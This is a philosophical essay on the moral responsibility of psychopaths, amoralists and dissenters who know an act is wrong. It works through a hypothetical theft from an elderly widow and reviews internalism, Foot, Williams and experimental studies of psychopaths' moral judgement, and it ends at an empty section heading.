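# Moral responsibility of agents who know right from wrong but do not accept moral authority

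## Three agents who know an act is wrong and do it anyway

Moral responsibility is the relation between people and their conduct that makes praise or blame fitting. It differs from causing something, as a storm causes flood damage, and from having a duty, such as a country's responsibility to help an ally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* explains that to judge someone morally responsible is to credit that person with certain powers and capacities and to see the act as an exercise of them. Normal adults may have these capacities, but most philosophers think that very young children and animals lack them.

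Philosophers disagree about which capacities a person needs to be morally responsible. They disagree most about people who can correctly say that an act is wrong but do it anyway, and who do not accept the norms by which others judge them. Criminal courts face the same problem when a defendant knew the law but seems not to have understood, or not to have cared, why anyone should obey it.

### One theft, three thieves

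Suppose a widow of eighty-four asks the man next door to help her with online banking. He memorises her password and, over a month, moves all her savings, £11,000, into his own account. She finds out when her heating payment fails. Her daughter asks the man whether it is wrong to steal an old woman's savings, and he says that it is. Three different kinds of agent could act as he did and give that answer.

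He could be an idealised psychopath, a figure philosophers invented for the sake of argument. He is generally rational and plans well, but he cannot see another person's pain as a reason not to cause it. To him, the widow's fear of a cold winter is a fact about her, like her height. Jim Baxter's *Moral Responsibility and the Psychopath* describes someone like this, who sees other people as obstacles or tools. Baxter suggests that trying to explain to him why their needs should matter is like describing colours to a person who sees only in black and white.

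He could instead be an amoralist, who understands moral rules but sees no reason to follow them. The amoralist could explain very well why the theft is cruel, then ask why that should stop him. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume described a similar figure, the "sensible knave", who keeps the general rule of honesty but profits from every safe exception to it. Erick Ramirez, in *Psychopathy, Moral Reasons, and Responsibility*, treats the knave as an early portrait of a psychopath. He also notes that Hume left open whether the knave understands moral reasons but is not moved by them, which would make him an amoralist, or does not understand them at all.

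Or he could be a dissenter, whose own moral convictions conflict with the shared code. This thief believes that private property robs everyone who has none, and he gives the £11,000 to a family facing eviction. When he tells the daughter that the theft is wrong, he means that it breaks the rules people in that street live by, and he thinks those rules are unjust.

So the three agents give the same answer but mean different things by it. The amoralist uses "wrong" as the daughter does, while the dissenter is reporting on a code he rejects. The idealised psychopath has learned to apply the word correctly, and philosophers dispute whether he means anything more by it.

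All three agents have the facts right. Baxter contrasts the psychopath with someone with a paranoid delusion who attacks a stranger he believes is a hostile alien. That attacker misunderstands what he is doing, whereas the man next door knows whose money it is, knows that she has not agreed, and can predict what the loss will do to her. He also acts under no threat or irresistible urge. If anything reduces his responsibility, it must be his relation to the norm he breaks.

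### Psychopaths in the clinic

Real patients differ from the figure philosophers discuss. The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley described such patients in *The Mask of Sanity* (1941), and his description shaped the modern diagnosis of psychopathy. His patients had repeatedly gone to prison or hospital for acts such as cheque fraud, theft, bigamy and assault, but most of them had never killed anyone. They claimed to know right from wrong, which Cleckley thought was a performance. He wrote of one patient, "Frank", "He can repeat the words", and added that Frank had no way of realising that he did not understand them (quoted in Ramirez). Cleckley listed sixteen traits that most of these patients shared, including superficial charm, untruthfulness, and a lack of remorse and shame.

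The psychologist Robert Hare later turned this kind of portrait into the Psychopathy Checklist, whose revised version has twenty items. A clinician interviews the subject, reads the file, and scores each item 0, 1 or 2 according to how strongly the subject shows the trait, so the maximum score is 40. According to Ramirez, ordinary people score about 5 or 6 and prisoners average between 12 and 18. The cut-off for a diagnosis lies between 25 and 30, depending on the country, and between 15 and 38 per cent of male prisoners score 25 or more. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, stresses that the scores form a continuum and that the cut-off is a convention.

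Some items on the checklist concern emotion and dealings with other people, such as callousness, pathological lying and lack of remorse. Others concern conduct, such as impulsivity, irresponsibility and a lack of realistic long-term goals. Baxter writes that the checklist does not depend on a subject's criminal history, which is hard to reconcile with items such as juvenile delinquency and revocation of conditional release. This has some importance because the social scientist Barbara Wootton argued in 1959 that it is circular to base a diagnosis on someone's crimes and then use it to excuse those crimes.

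A diagnosed psychopath can differ greatly from the idealised one. A subject could score 0 for both callousness and lack of remorse but get full marks on the other eighteen items, for a total of 36. Such a profile may be rare, but it is arithmetically possible, so a high score does not establish the one incapacity that defines the idealised psychopath. Philosophers also stipulate that their psychopath reasons well in general, whereas patients score higher for living impulsively and aimlessly. Researchers dispute what the checklist measures. An argument about the idealised psychopath therefore applies to a particular prisoner only if that prisoner has the incapacity in question.

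### Three things that "moral authority" can mean

Moral norms have authority if they bind an agent regardless of what the agent wants. *Shared* moral authority can mean any of three things, and the thieves differ over them.

They may mean reasons that hold regardless of what anyone says. The widow's cold house is a reason not to take her money, even if the law allowed the transfer and nobody complained.

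They may mean the standing of other people to make claims on us. The widow can tell the man next door that he may not do this *to her*, which is more than observing that her life has got worse. In his 1962 lecture *Freedom and Resentment*, P. F. Strawson made this kind of demand central to the subject. He said that people who deal with one another demand some degree of goodwill or regard, and mind very much when it is missing.

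Or they may mean a community's code, the rules that its members teach and enforce, which could have been different. An outsider can know such a code thoroughly. Ramirez imagines an atheist living among believers who keep a day of rest because they think God commands it. She knows the rule and partly understands how her neighbours reason from it. She still works that day because she judges that there is no sufficient reason not to.

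| | Reasons that hold whatever anyone says | The widow's standing to make claims | The community's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idealised psychopath | Cannot see her suffering as a reason | Notices her demand only as a nuisance or a risk | Knows it, and keeps it when a breach would cost him |
| Amoralist | Understands the reason that others see, and denies that it is a reason for him | Understands her claim, and does not treat it as binding | Knows it, and keeps it when that pays |
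| Dissenter | Accepts such reasons, and thinks need the weightiest of them | Accepts that he owes her an answer, and denies that he owes her the money | Rejects its rules on property |

The dissenter accepts a good deal of moral authority but disagrees about what it requires. He would feel guilty if he had kept £500 of the money for himself, and he would expect the widow to listen to his reasons as he listens to hers.

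The psychopath and the amoralist might act alike on every occasion, but the psychopath cannot treat a moral claim as binding, while the amoralist can and does not. This difference may be less firm than it looks in the table. If no argument or experience could ever lead the amoralist to treat the widow's claim as binding, it is hard to say in what sense he could.

### Attribution, blame and defence

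The philosopher Gary Watson distinguished attributability from accountability. An act is attributable to an agent when it expresses the agent's own character or judgement, but it may still be unfair to blame the agent for it, which is a question of accountability. Ramirez illustrates attributability with sore toes. If an earthquake shakes books onto your feet, the injury is nobody's act, and an infant who knocks the same books down is not yet the kind of agent the injury could reflect on. A man who stamps on your toes out of malice has shown you something about himself. Similarly, a software error that emptied the widow's account would not express anyone's judgement, but a month of secret transfers is evidence of what the man next door cares about and how little her security matters to him.

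An agent is accountable when others may fairly hold that agent to a demand and blame or punish a breach of it. These responses range from a cold look to a prison sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that because they are unwelcome to the person who receives them, they raise a problem of fairness that attribution does not. The daughter could be certain that the theft was cruel and that the cruelty was the thief's own, and still wonder whether it is fair to blame a man who was never able to grasp what was wrong with it.

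Much of this blaming takes the form of what Strawson called reactive attitudes, which include resentment, indignation, guilt, gratitude and similar responses to how people treat one another. In his example, someone steps on another person's hand. It may hurt just as much if it happens by accident while the person is trying to help, but the victim resents it far more if it was done out of contempt or malice. The widow's resentment, her daughter's indignation on her behalf, and the guilt that the man might feel are all reactive attitudes, and all respond to the regard or disregard that the theft expressed. The daughter could instead change the passwords, warn the neighbors and feel no more anger than she would at a burst pipe. Strawson called this the objective attitude, in which one sees a person as someone to manage, treat or avoid. He thought one can fight or even negotiate with such a person,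 but can only pretend to reason with him.

The man next door may also offer a defence. J. L. Austin (1956), in *A Plea for Excuses*, separated two kinds of defence that people easily confuse. Someone who offers a justification accepts responsibility for the act but denies that it was bad. Someone who offers an excuse admits that the act was bad but accepts only part of the responsibility, or none. In Austin's example of a dropped tea-tray, "an emotional storm was about to break out" is a justification, since the crash served a purpose, while "there was a wasp" is an excuse. *The Mark of Responsibility*, an essay in the philosophy of law, distinguishes the two by the agent's reasons. Someone who justifies an act claims to have done it for adequate reasons, while someone who excuses it concedes that they did not.

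The dissenter offers a justification. He thinks taking the money was right, and he would do it again. A lawyer for the idealised psychopath would concede that the theft was wrong but offer the excuse that her client could not see why. The amoralist has neither defence readily available, because he admits that the theft was wrong and claims no incapacity.

The psychopath's excuse concerns the agent rather than the occasion. Strawson distinguished pleas about the occasion ("he didn't know", "he was pushed") from pleas about the agent ("he's only a child"). Watson called pleas about the agent exemptions and kept the word "excuse" for pleas about the occasion. In Austin's wider sense both are excuses, since someone who makes either plea admits that the act was wrong but denies responsibility. An exemption would also cover the man's next theft, and it would give the widow reason to stop treating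 him as someone of whom she can demand anything.

### From knowing a rule to acting on it

There are several steps between hearing of a rule and keeping it, and a person can stop at any of them. *Knowing* the rule against theft means being able to state it and identify the acts it forbids. *Understanding* it also requires grasping what the rule protects well enough to see why emptying a widow's bank account is worse than parking across her driveway, and to judge new cases without being told the answer. *Accepting* the rule means treating it as binding on oneself. *Acting* on it means letting it guide what one does when there is a chance to steal.

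An ordinary thief knows the rule against stealing, understands it and accepts that it binds him, but he takes a widow's savings because he has debts. Afterwards he cannot look her in the eye. The idealised psychopath knows the rule but at best partly understands it, since he can predict that people will object to the theft but cannot see the widow's suffering as the reason. The amoralist understands the rule but does not accept it. The dissenter also understands the community's rule without accepting it, but he knows, understands, accepts and keeps a rule of his own.

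Philosophers use the term normative competence for the ability to recognise norms and act on that recognition. The definition doesn't specify which norms. The idealised psychopath can easily follow a bank's terms of service and the etiquette of having tea with a neighbour. He therefore has normative competence if competence with norms in general is enough, but he seems to lack it if he must recognise moral norms as moral.

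The dispute over responsibility is about which of these steps an agent must be able to take. *Responsibility status of the psychopath* identifies the psychopath as a case that divides two camps. Some theorists hold that a general capacity for practical reasoning is enough for an agent to be held responsible. Others also require an ability to grasp moral reasons and respond to them. On the first view, all three thieves can be held responsible. The second excludes the idealised psychopath, and whether it includes the amoralist depends on what counts as being able to respond.

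Intuition does not settle whether psychopaths are morally responsible. The philosopher R. Jay Wallace lists them among the "accepted exemptions" from responsibility, but Baxter objects that this exemption is not generally accepted. He has trouble finding his own intuition about psychopaths, and the people he has talked to report the same trouble. He does think it clear that a lack of concern for others is not an excuse by itself. Many selfish people lack concern, and nobody excuses them for it. Anyone who wants to excuse the idealised psychopath has to show that his unconcern differs in kind from theirs.

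## Knowing a moral rule and accepting its authority

One way to defend the idealised psychopath is to deny that he knew the theft was wrong. He told the daughter that it was, but he was not at all reluctant to do the same again. Some philosophers argue that a person who calls an act wrong but is completely unmoved by this does not really believe it is wrong. If they are right, the amoralist does not really believe that what he calls wrong is wrong.

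### Can a moral judgement leave someone cold?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), moral judgements normally motivate people. Someone who thinks it right to keep a promise usually feels some motivation to keep it, and if she decides that helping a stranger matters more, her motivation shifts too. Philosophers disagree about whether this connection is necessary. Motivational internalists hold that nobody can sincerely judge an act wrong without being at least somewhat motivated to avoid it. Motivational externalists hold that the motivation comes from something else, such as sympathy or a wish to be moral, which a person might lack.

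Internalists do not claim that the motivation always wins. The ordinary thief with debts felt the pull and gave in to a stronger one. Most internalists also accept that depression or weakness of will can block it. The amoralist is harder for them to explain, because he is healthy, reasons well and feels nothing. They argue as follows:

1. Anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong has some motivation not to do it, unless depression, weakness of will or another form of irrationality interferes.
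2. The amoralist has no such motivation, and nothing is interfering.
3. So the amoralist does not sincerely judge the theft wrong.

David Brink, in *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989), argued in the opposite direction:

1. There could be an amoralist who understands moral words and sincerely judges the theft wrong, but does not care.
2. If internalism were true, there could be no such person.
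3. So internalism is false.

Internalists need to explain what the amoralist is doing when he says "wrong". R. M. Hare answered in 1963 that the amoralist uses the word in "inverted commas". *The Externalist and the Amoralist* (Lenman 1999), which defends internalism against Brink, explains that such a speaker is in effect making a sociological claim about what people conventionally call wrong. An amoralist could apply his neighbours' moral code better than they can, just as an atheist can interpret Scripture better than believers do.

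Brink complained that the inverted-commas reading does not take the amoralist seriously enough. Lenman replies that if this reading explains apparent amoralists, they are not evidence for externalism. He adds that externalists who insist that a sincere amoralist is at least conceivable are assuming what they have to prove. But internalists who rule out the amoralist because internalism is true are equally assuming their own conclusion.

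Lenman also imagines a planet called Amorality, where scientists in university morality departments discover the moral facts and record them accurately, but nobody lets the findings affect what they want or do. He finds this preposterous, and thinks it should not be if externalism is true. The inhabitants also could not all be using "good" in inverted commas, to mean only what their fellows consider good, because some people have to use the word in earnest for others to use it that way. Otherwise "good" would mean what their fellows consider their fellows consider good, and so on without end.

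This argument works well against a whole planet of amoralists, but less well against one amoralist living among people who mean their moral claims. Some internalists have weakened their view to allow for him. On a "communal" version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Jon Tresan, a belief counts as moral only if beliefs with that content motivate people in the believer's community. The amoralist's belief about theft meets this condition because the same belief motivates his neighbors.

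Michael Smith defended internalism in *The Moral Problem* (1994) with an argument about changes of mind. If a woman who protests outside an abortion clinic becomes convinced that abortion is permissible, we expect her to stop protesting. Smith thought that externalists could explain this only by saying that good people have a general desire to do whatever is right, and that all their other moral concerns follow from it. He called such a desire a "fetish", since a good person cares about other people directly. Externalists answer that someone can want to be moral and also care directly about other people.

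Even if Smith is right, his argument covers only good, strong-willed people, which excludes the amoralist. His internalism applies only to people who are practically rational, so it allows an unmoved thief to judge the theft wrong but implies that he is irrational. The philosopher Adina Roskies objects that if being practically rational just means wanting to do what one judges best, Smith's internalism is true by definition. Smith would need an independent reason to say that a man who planned a month of secret transfers without a mistake is irrational.

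Externalists also cite real people, usually psychopaths and people with depression (Bromwich 2013). Roskies used patients with damage to the ventromedial cortex, a region at the front of the brain. These patients reason about moral questions at a normal level, but often fail to act on their answers and lack the normal skin response to emotionally charged stimuli. She called them a "walking counterexample" to internalism. Her critics reply that the patients lack moral concepts, or use moral words only to report what others consider right, or are motivated after all. The findings do not rule out any of these readings.

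I think a more ordinary case is stronger evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has worked for the sick and poor for twenty years because she thinks she ought to. One day she decides she has done enough. She still thinks she ought to continue but no longer feels any motivation to, though she is not depressed. It is hard to believe that she has stopped knowing something she knew last year. Internalists can accommodate her case by requiring only that related judgements, such as her own earlier ones, motivated her. This weaker requirement would also accommodate an amoralist who used to have a conscience.

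So indifference alone is weak evidence that the amoralist does not know the theft was wrong. The inverted-commas reading is more plausible for the idealised psychopath, who may never have learned what other people use the word "wrong" for.

### Foot's comparison with etiquette

Even if the amoralist does judge the theft wrong, he can still ask why that should stop him. This question is about reasons, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* treats it as quite different from the question of whether judgements motivate.

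Philippa Foot's 1972 paper *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* examines whether moral rules have authority over people who don't care about them. A hypothetical imperative depends on what someone wants. If you want your coffee hot, you should warm the jug, but if you don't care, you can ignore the advice. Moral requirements seem to be different. If a man says he doesn't care about a widow, we still say that he shouldn't steal from her. Kant called such requirements categorical, and many philosophers have inferred that they give everyone a reason to act, whatever that person wants.

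Foot replied that the rules of etiquette also still apply to people who do not care about them. The lecture notes *Foot's "Morality As A System of Hypothetical Imperatives"* quote her example of the rule that an invitation written in the third person should be answered in the third person. The rule applies even to a guest who has good reasons for ignoring "this piece of nonsense", or who does not care. Few people would conclude that the guest must have a reason to obey it. A "should" can therefore apply to someone regardless of what he wants without giving him a reason. Anyone who claims that moral requirements do more than this has to show how, and Foot thought that nobody had. She concluded that moral judgements "have no better claim to be categorical imperatives" than statements about etiquette.

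Foot denied that someone who ignores morality must be irrational, but she did not mean that theft is as trivial as a badly worded reply. As Women in Parenthesis' *Philippa Foot Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives article for teachers* (2021) explains, someone who ignores etiquette is rude and someone who ignores morality is immoral or amoral, and we can still condemn both.

Her comparison shows that the idea of moral authority is ambiguous. The claim that moral norms bind the man next door whatever he wants could mean that they apply to him or that they give him a reason to comply. The amoralist can accept that they apply and deny that they give him a reason, much as a guest at a club might admit that he is breaking the dress code and keep his trainers on. If Foot is right, the daughter can truthfully tell him that the theft was wrong and cruel, but she can truthfully say he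 had a reason to leave the money alone only if the theft damages something he cares about.

Nakul Krishna writes that early in her career Foot saw "an element of deception in the official line about morality" but later abandoned this position. Her demand for a proof does not depend on whether she still believed there was none.

### Williams on blaming someone who had no reason

Bernard Williams reached a similar conclusion from a general theory of reasons. For Kant, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Williams, Bernard Arthur Owen (1929–2003)* (1998), knowing that something is right is enough to give me a reason to do it. Williams thought that a reason must connect with some motivation I already have. He called reasons that do so "internal", and argued that there are no others. On the usual reading, his argument is this:

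1. If someone has a reason to do something, it must be possible for that reason to motivate him.
2. A reason can motivate someone only if he can reach it by reasoning from what he already cares about.
3. So someone has a reason to do something only if sound reasoning from what he already cares about could lead him to do it.

*The Obscurity of Internal Reasons* argues that this reading misunderstands him, but it is the version that most of his critics attack.

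Williams took a broad view of sound reasoning, which Bagley (2017) explains in *Properly Proleptic Blame* as including correcting mistakes and using one's imagination. You might have a reason to take up bird-watching, even if you have no wish to, if you would see its appeal after thinking properly about what it involves. Likewise, the man next door has a reason to leave the money alone if picturing the widow in an unheated house would make him care, even if he has never pictured it. But no amount of imagination would make the idealised psychopath care about her. Williams called such a person a "hard case". The widow's suffering gives him no reason to leave the money alone, though he may have other reasons to do so, such as avoiding prison.

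This makes it hard to say what "you ought not to have done that" means when the daughter says it to him. Ng (2022), in *Blame Without Reasons*, points out that we usually blame people because we think they had reasons to act otherwise. If people have only internal reasons, we should blame them only for neglecting those reasons, but we blame them for much else too.

Williams answered that blame can be "proleptic", meaning that it treats a person as already having a reason and may thereby help to give him one. Most people want the respect of those they respect. When someone who wants such respect learns what others expected of him, he gains a reason to meet their expectations that he may not have had before. If the man next door wants the daughter's respect, her blame could give him a reason not to rob anyone else.

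Bagley objects that this is often the wrong reason. If the man apologises only because the daughter is upset, she will probably feel insulted, because she wants him to see what he did to her mother. Bagley suggests that someone's attitudes often leave open what he would conclude if he reasoned soundly. Blaming him then means demanding that he reason towards recognising the wrong. This gives blame a purpose when the offender could come to recognise the wrong, but not when he is an idealised psychopath, who cannot. Bagley thinks contempt or rejection is a better response to the psychopath than resentment.

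So on Williams's theory, the daughter can still call the psychopath cruel and have nothing more to do with him. She would be mistaken only if she accused him of ignoring a reason he had.

### Could he have had a reason anyway?

Defenders of external reasons think the daughter's accusation could be correct. In their view, the thief ignored a reason he had, even if no reasoning could have brought him to care about the widow. But to answer Foot, they must explain how he came to have that reason.

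In *The Moral Problem*, Smith argued that people have reason to do what everyone would want if they were fully informed and had coherent desires that could survive all reasoned criticism. If they would all want widows to keep their savings, the thief has a reason not to steal them, and his indifference is a failure of reason. Even Williams could accept this, because he left open the possibility that sound reasoning would lead everyone to be moral, in which case there would be no hard cases.

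Thirty years later, in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) calls that route to his conclusion "a dead end". He now starts from the idea that an agent has and exercises the capacities to know the world and to satisfy its desires in it. Someone who wonders whether he can know anything just by thinking discovers that he knows he exists, and in making that discovery he has already acted on a desire and a belief. Smith argues that any agent who can reflect in this way is subject to moral requirements, and the man next door surely can.

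The last step is the difficult one. The thief seems to have exercised both capacities well, since he knew a great deal about the widow's bank account and satisfied his desire for her money. Smith has to show that being an agent requires more of the thief than this. Even if Smith succeeds, the daughter's doubt about fairness remains.

### Knowledge about morality

Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, offers a different argument that the psychopath does not know the theft was wrong. In one experiment, people with high psychopathy scores separated moral wrongs from breaches of convention as well as other participants did. The researchers concluded that their moral knowledge was intact. Levy replies that the task really asked them to predict what most people would say. An anthropologist can learn which acts a community calls wrong without believing that any of them are. She has knowledge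 about the community's morality, but does not share its moral beliefs. Levy thinks many psychopaths are in the same position with respect to everyone's morality. His argument has three steps:

1. A person knows that an act is wrong only if he believes that it is wrong.
2. Someone can apply the word "wrong" correctly by following how other people use it, without believing that anything is wrong.
3. So correct answers do not show that the psychopath knows the theft was wrong.

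Levy's claim does not depend on internalism, so an externalist could accept it. An internalist infers from the psychopath's lack of motivation that he lacks the moral belief. Levy instead predicts that psychopaths will deny that some moral rules bind them if researchers ask the right questions and the psychopaths have nothing to gain by making a good impression. Levy grants that psychopaths know the rules and may have other kinds of moral knowledge, but argues that they do not understand acts as wrong because of the distress they cause.

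I find the argument convincing as a warning against reading too much into a correct answer. The prediction is less useful than it looks, because an amoralist would also deny that the rules bind him but may still believe that the theft was wrong. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to ask the psychopath both whether the widow's suffering makes the theft wrong and whether he has to care.

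Finlay (2011), in *The Selves and the Shoemaker*, shows how easily such differences disappear. He was replying to David Shoemaker, who had argued that psychopaths' emotional deficits make them insensitive to moral reasons and therefore not morally responsible. Finlay found three ambiguities in the argument:

- **The emotional deficit.** The psychopath may fail only to share the widow's fear, or he may also fail to understand it.
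- **Insensitivity to moral reasons.** He may know that her fear is a reason against the theft and be unmoved by it, or he may not know that it is a reason.
- **Moral judgement.** When he calls the theft wrong, he may be deferring to other people's views about what counts as a reason, or expressing his own.

A man who understands the widow's fear but does not share it can still know that it is a reason and simply not be moved by it. Finlay thinks excusing him would make it "too easy to escape being blameworthy". He agrees with Levy that psychopaths' moral judgements are deferential. Their verdicts differ only slightly from other people's, but they give other people's welfare no weight when deciding what to do. Finlay also thinks psychopaths often misunderstand emotions, which would explain their mistakes.

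But Finlay does not think a deferential judgement is always an excuse. On a view he sketches, someone is morally responsible for a wrong if he did it intentionally, knew the facts that made it wrong, and had no false belief that would excuse him. The man next door knew the facts, and if he understood what the loss meant for the widow, he could be blameworthy even though he only ever used "wrong" as other people use it. If he did not understand, he may have an excuse. Levy's argument about knowledge therefore excuses the psychopath only if responsibility requires moral belief rather than knowledge of the facts that make an act wrong.

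In *Holding Psychopaths Responsible*, Matravers doubts that anyone can settle whether psychopaths are morally responsible without metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and where their authority comes from. He was responding to a 2007 paper in which Levy hoped to avoid metaethical debates because they are even more controversial than the question about psychopaths. Matravers agrees that they are, but Kantians think morality depends on practical reasoning, Humeans think it depends on sympathy, and Aristotelians think it requires both, so they will look for different incapacities in the same psychopath. Levy's later argument has a similar problem. Hare and Foot would disagree about whether someone who denies that a rule binds him can still believe that breaking it is wrong, because the answer depends on what "wrong" means.

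### What "he knew it was wrong" could mean

The daughter might tell her mother that the man next door knew it was wrong. Whether she is right, and what she can fault him for, depends on which of these views is correct:

| View | Did he know the theft was wrong? | What she can fault him for |
|---|---|---|
| Hare's internalism | No, if he was wholly unmoved. He knew that other people call it wrong | Cruelty, but not acting against his own moral judgement |
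| Smith's internalism | He may have, but then his indifference was irrational | Doing wrong, and a failure of reason |
| Brink's externalism | Yes, if he understood the word and meant it | Doing what he himself judged wrong |
| Foot on etiquette | He may have, without having a reason to refrain | Cruelty and dishonesty, but not irrationality |
| Williams on reasons | He may have, without having a reason to refrain | Cruelty, and ignoring a reason only if he could have reached it from what he cared about |
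| Levy | The psychopath knew the rule, but not that her distress made the theft wrong | Breaking a rule that he knew others took seriously |
| Finlay | The psychopath's judgement was borrowed, but he may have known the facts that made it wrong | Indifference to those facts, if he understood them |

No one who holds these views disputes that he had the facts and the rule right. For the amoralist, the remaining question is whether he could judge the theft wrong and not care, and the case of the woman who stopped her charity work suggests that he could. For the idealised psychopath, the question is whether he ever understood why her suffering made the theft wrong, which his answer to the daughter does not settle.

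## What experiments show about psychopaths' moral judgement

Psychologists have asked prisoners, patients and students with psychopathic traits difficult questions about right and wrong. The results most strongly suggest that people with high psychopathy scores generally know which acts other people call wrong, which is the first of the four steps between hearing of a rule and keeping it. There is less evidence about whether they understand why those acts are wrong, or accept the rules against them. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) note that the mixed findings have left researchers puzzled about how normal moral knowledge can accompany abnormally immoral behaviour.

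### Is hitting still wrong if the teacher allows it?

The best-known experiments use the moral/conventional task, which psychologists first designed for children. It works as follows:

1. The experimenter describes a transgression. Some transgressions hurt a person, as when one child hits another. Others only break a convention, as when a pupil talks in class.
2. The participant says whether the act is wrong, how serious it is, and why.
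3. The experimenter then takes the rule away. Suppose the teacher says that anyone may do it. Is it still wrong?

Children as young as three say that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but that hitting and hair-pulling are wrong even with the teacher's permission. Under the standard scoring, participants grasp the distinction between moral and conventional transgressions if they treat moral ones as more serious, as wrong whatever the teacher says, and as wrong because of what they do to the victim.

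In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave the task to a small group of psychopaths in custody. They tended to say that breaking a convention would be wrong even with permission. This is the opposite of what one would expect if they had learned morality as a list of arbitrary rules, since they would then say that hitting is fine once the teacher permits it. On this evidence, a typical adult psychopath thinks that breaking a convention, such as by wearing pyjamas to a restaurant, is as strictly forbidden as hitting someone.

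Blair thought that his participants insisted that every rule matters because they wanted to look reformed and hoped for early release. He traced their failure to a lack of empathy. Someone who feels nothing at a victim's distress may not see that distress as a reason against an act whether or not a rule forbids it, and so may see hitting a person as the same kind of wrong as parking on a double yellow line. But as Levy points out, the same answers could mean that psychopaths regard all rules as moral ones. If the participants were saying whatever they thought would get them released, their answers support neither reading.

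Other results complicate Blair's explanation. In a study Levy describes, young people with high psychopathy scores could tell moral from conventional transgressions, but could not reliably do so by considering whether an authority might permit the act. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don’t care*, add that young psychopaths tend to call most transgressions permissible, while adult psychopaths tend to call most of them forbidden. It is hard to see why the same emotional deficit would produce opposite mistakes at different ages. Cima and her colleagues also object that Blair tested adults with stories written for children.

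Levy gives examples in which seriousness, independence from authority and harm to a victim do not go together, which is a problem for the task because it assumes that they do. Pinching someone hurts, but it is less serious than blocking the entrance to a motorway at rush hour. A boxer can waive his right not to be punched, yet the rule against punching people is a moral one. A believer who thinks that acts are wrong only because God forbids them would make all morality depend on an authority, but this does not show that she cannot tell right from wrong.

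Concepts outside morality are also independent of authority. A teacher's permission to call a whale a fish does not make it one. Levy argues that nearly every concept applies because of certain facts, whatever anyone says about it. For hitting, the relevant fact is the victim's distress. So a psychopath who fails the task may have missed the importance of distress while understanding many other moral rules, such as those about loyalty or respect.

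### Taking away the reason to impress

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, changed the task so that nobody could look virtuous by condemning everything. They gave 109 prisoners with widely varying psychopathy scores a list of transgressions, told them that exactly half were wrong even without a rule against them, and asked them to identify that half.

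Their total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they sorted the list. Intelligence did, accounting for 54 per cent of the variation in their answers. The researchers wrote that the data were insufficient to infer that psychopaths *cannot* know what is morally wrong. This is more cautious than the conclusion Levy attributes to them, that psychopaths' moral knowledge is intact.

Levy's main objection is that the task asked prisoners to predict what most people would say. The result therefore shows only what they knew about other people's verdicts. He adds that the new instructions made the task easier, because a prisoner who knew that half the acts belonged in each category could start with those he was sure of and use the numbers to help him place the rest. Levy thinks the influence of intelligence supports this, since clever people are good at spotting patterns in how others use words.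 That is weak support, because intelligence helps with most tests, including tests of what people sincerely believe.

One detail fits Levy's account better. The checklist's affective facet, which covers traits such as callousness and lack of remorse, did predict worse sorting. Levy suggests that when prisoners could no longer work out the expected answer, they relied on their own judgement and made mistakes because they lacked empathy. However, the researchers examined several facets and only some predicted anything, so this finding needs replication before it can count as strong evidence.

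Even with these objections, the experiment is good evidence that prisoners with high total scores know right from wrong in the thinnest sense, because they could identify the acts that others condemn.

### Pushing a man off a bridge

Cima and colleagues gave 21 dilemmas to 14 psychopaths and 23 other offenders at a Dutch forensic hospital, and to 35 men with no convictions. In each dilemma, harming someone would bring some benefit, usually to a larger number of people. Seven of the harms were impersonal, such as flipping a switch that sends a runaway trolley towards one person instead of five. The other 14 were personal, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. Most people find personal harms harder to accept. A separate Dutch sample of 672 people had endorsed 75 per cent of the impersonal harms and only 37 per cent of the personal ones.

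All three groups showed this pattern, with no significant difference between them (*p* = 0.81, which means that chance alone would often produce differences this large). In case the psychopaths were lying about the dilemmas, the researchers also asked participants directly how important it is to keep a promise or not to steal. The psychopaths averaged 276 on this questionnaire, the men without convictions 286 and the other offenders 290, and chance could easily explain these differences too. Cima and colleagues concluded that psychopaths "know what is right or wrong, but simply don't care".

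Fourteen psychopaths are too few to support such a confident conclusion, because a study that small can easily miss a real difference. There were hints of one. In eight of the eleven personal dilemmas where the harm would help others, the psychopaths endorsed the harm more often than the comparison groups did, and in four of those the gap was between 20 and 40 percentage points. The psychopaths' checklist scores also raise a problem. The published table gives a mean of 27.08 with a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 8.61. A spread that wide is mathematically impossible if everyone in the group reached the cut-off of 26, so either the figure is a misprint or some members of the group were not psychopaths by the study's own definition.

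The second half of the conclusion, that psychopaths don't care, has even less support. In a stressful test, levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose significantly in the other two groups but not in the psychopaths. But someone can stay calm under stress and still care whether they do wrong.

The wording of the dilemmas also matters. Each ended by asking participants whether they would do the act, and someone might answer no because he thinks it is wrong, fears the police, or wants to please his doctors.

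In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) gave 102 French students moral dilemmas. In one, deadly fumes are rising towards 53 hospital patients, and the ventilation system could divert the fumes to a room where one patient is asleep. The students were asked both whether it was acceptable to divert the fumes and whether they would do it. They also filled in a questionnaire about their own psychopathic traits. For each ten extra points on its scale of emotional and interpersonal traits, the odds that a student would choose the sacrifice rose by about half (coefficient 0.40, *p* = 0.029). The same traits had no significant effect on whether students called the sacrifice acceptable (0.09, *p* = 0.601).

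This looks like the gap between judging and acting that the amoralist is supposed to have, but the evidence is slight. Only one of the two coefficients was significant, and the published results include no direct test of whether they differ. The students were also answering on paper, so their decisions to gas a patient had no real consequences.

The disagreement between earlier studies still needs an explanation. Tassy and colleagues thought that their distinction explained it, and wrote that Cima's team had found no abnormality because it asked whether each act was moral. But Cima's team actually asked "Would you", the wording that should have revealed the abnormality if Tassy and colleagues were right.

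### Personal standards and society's standards

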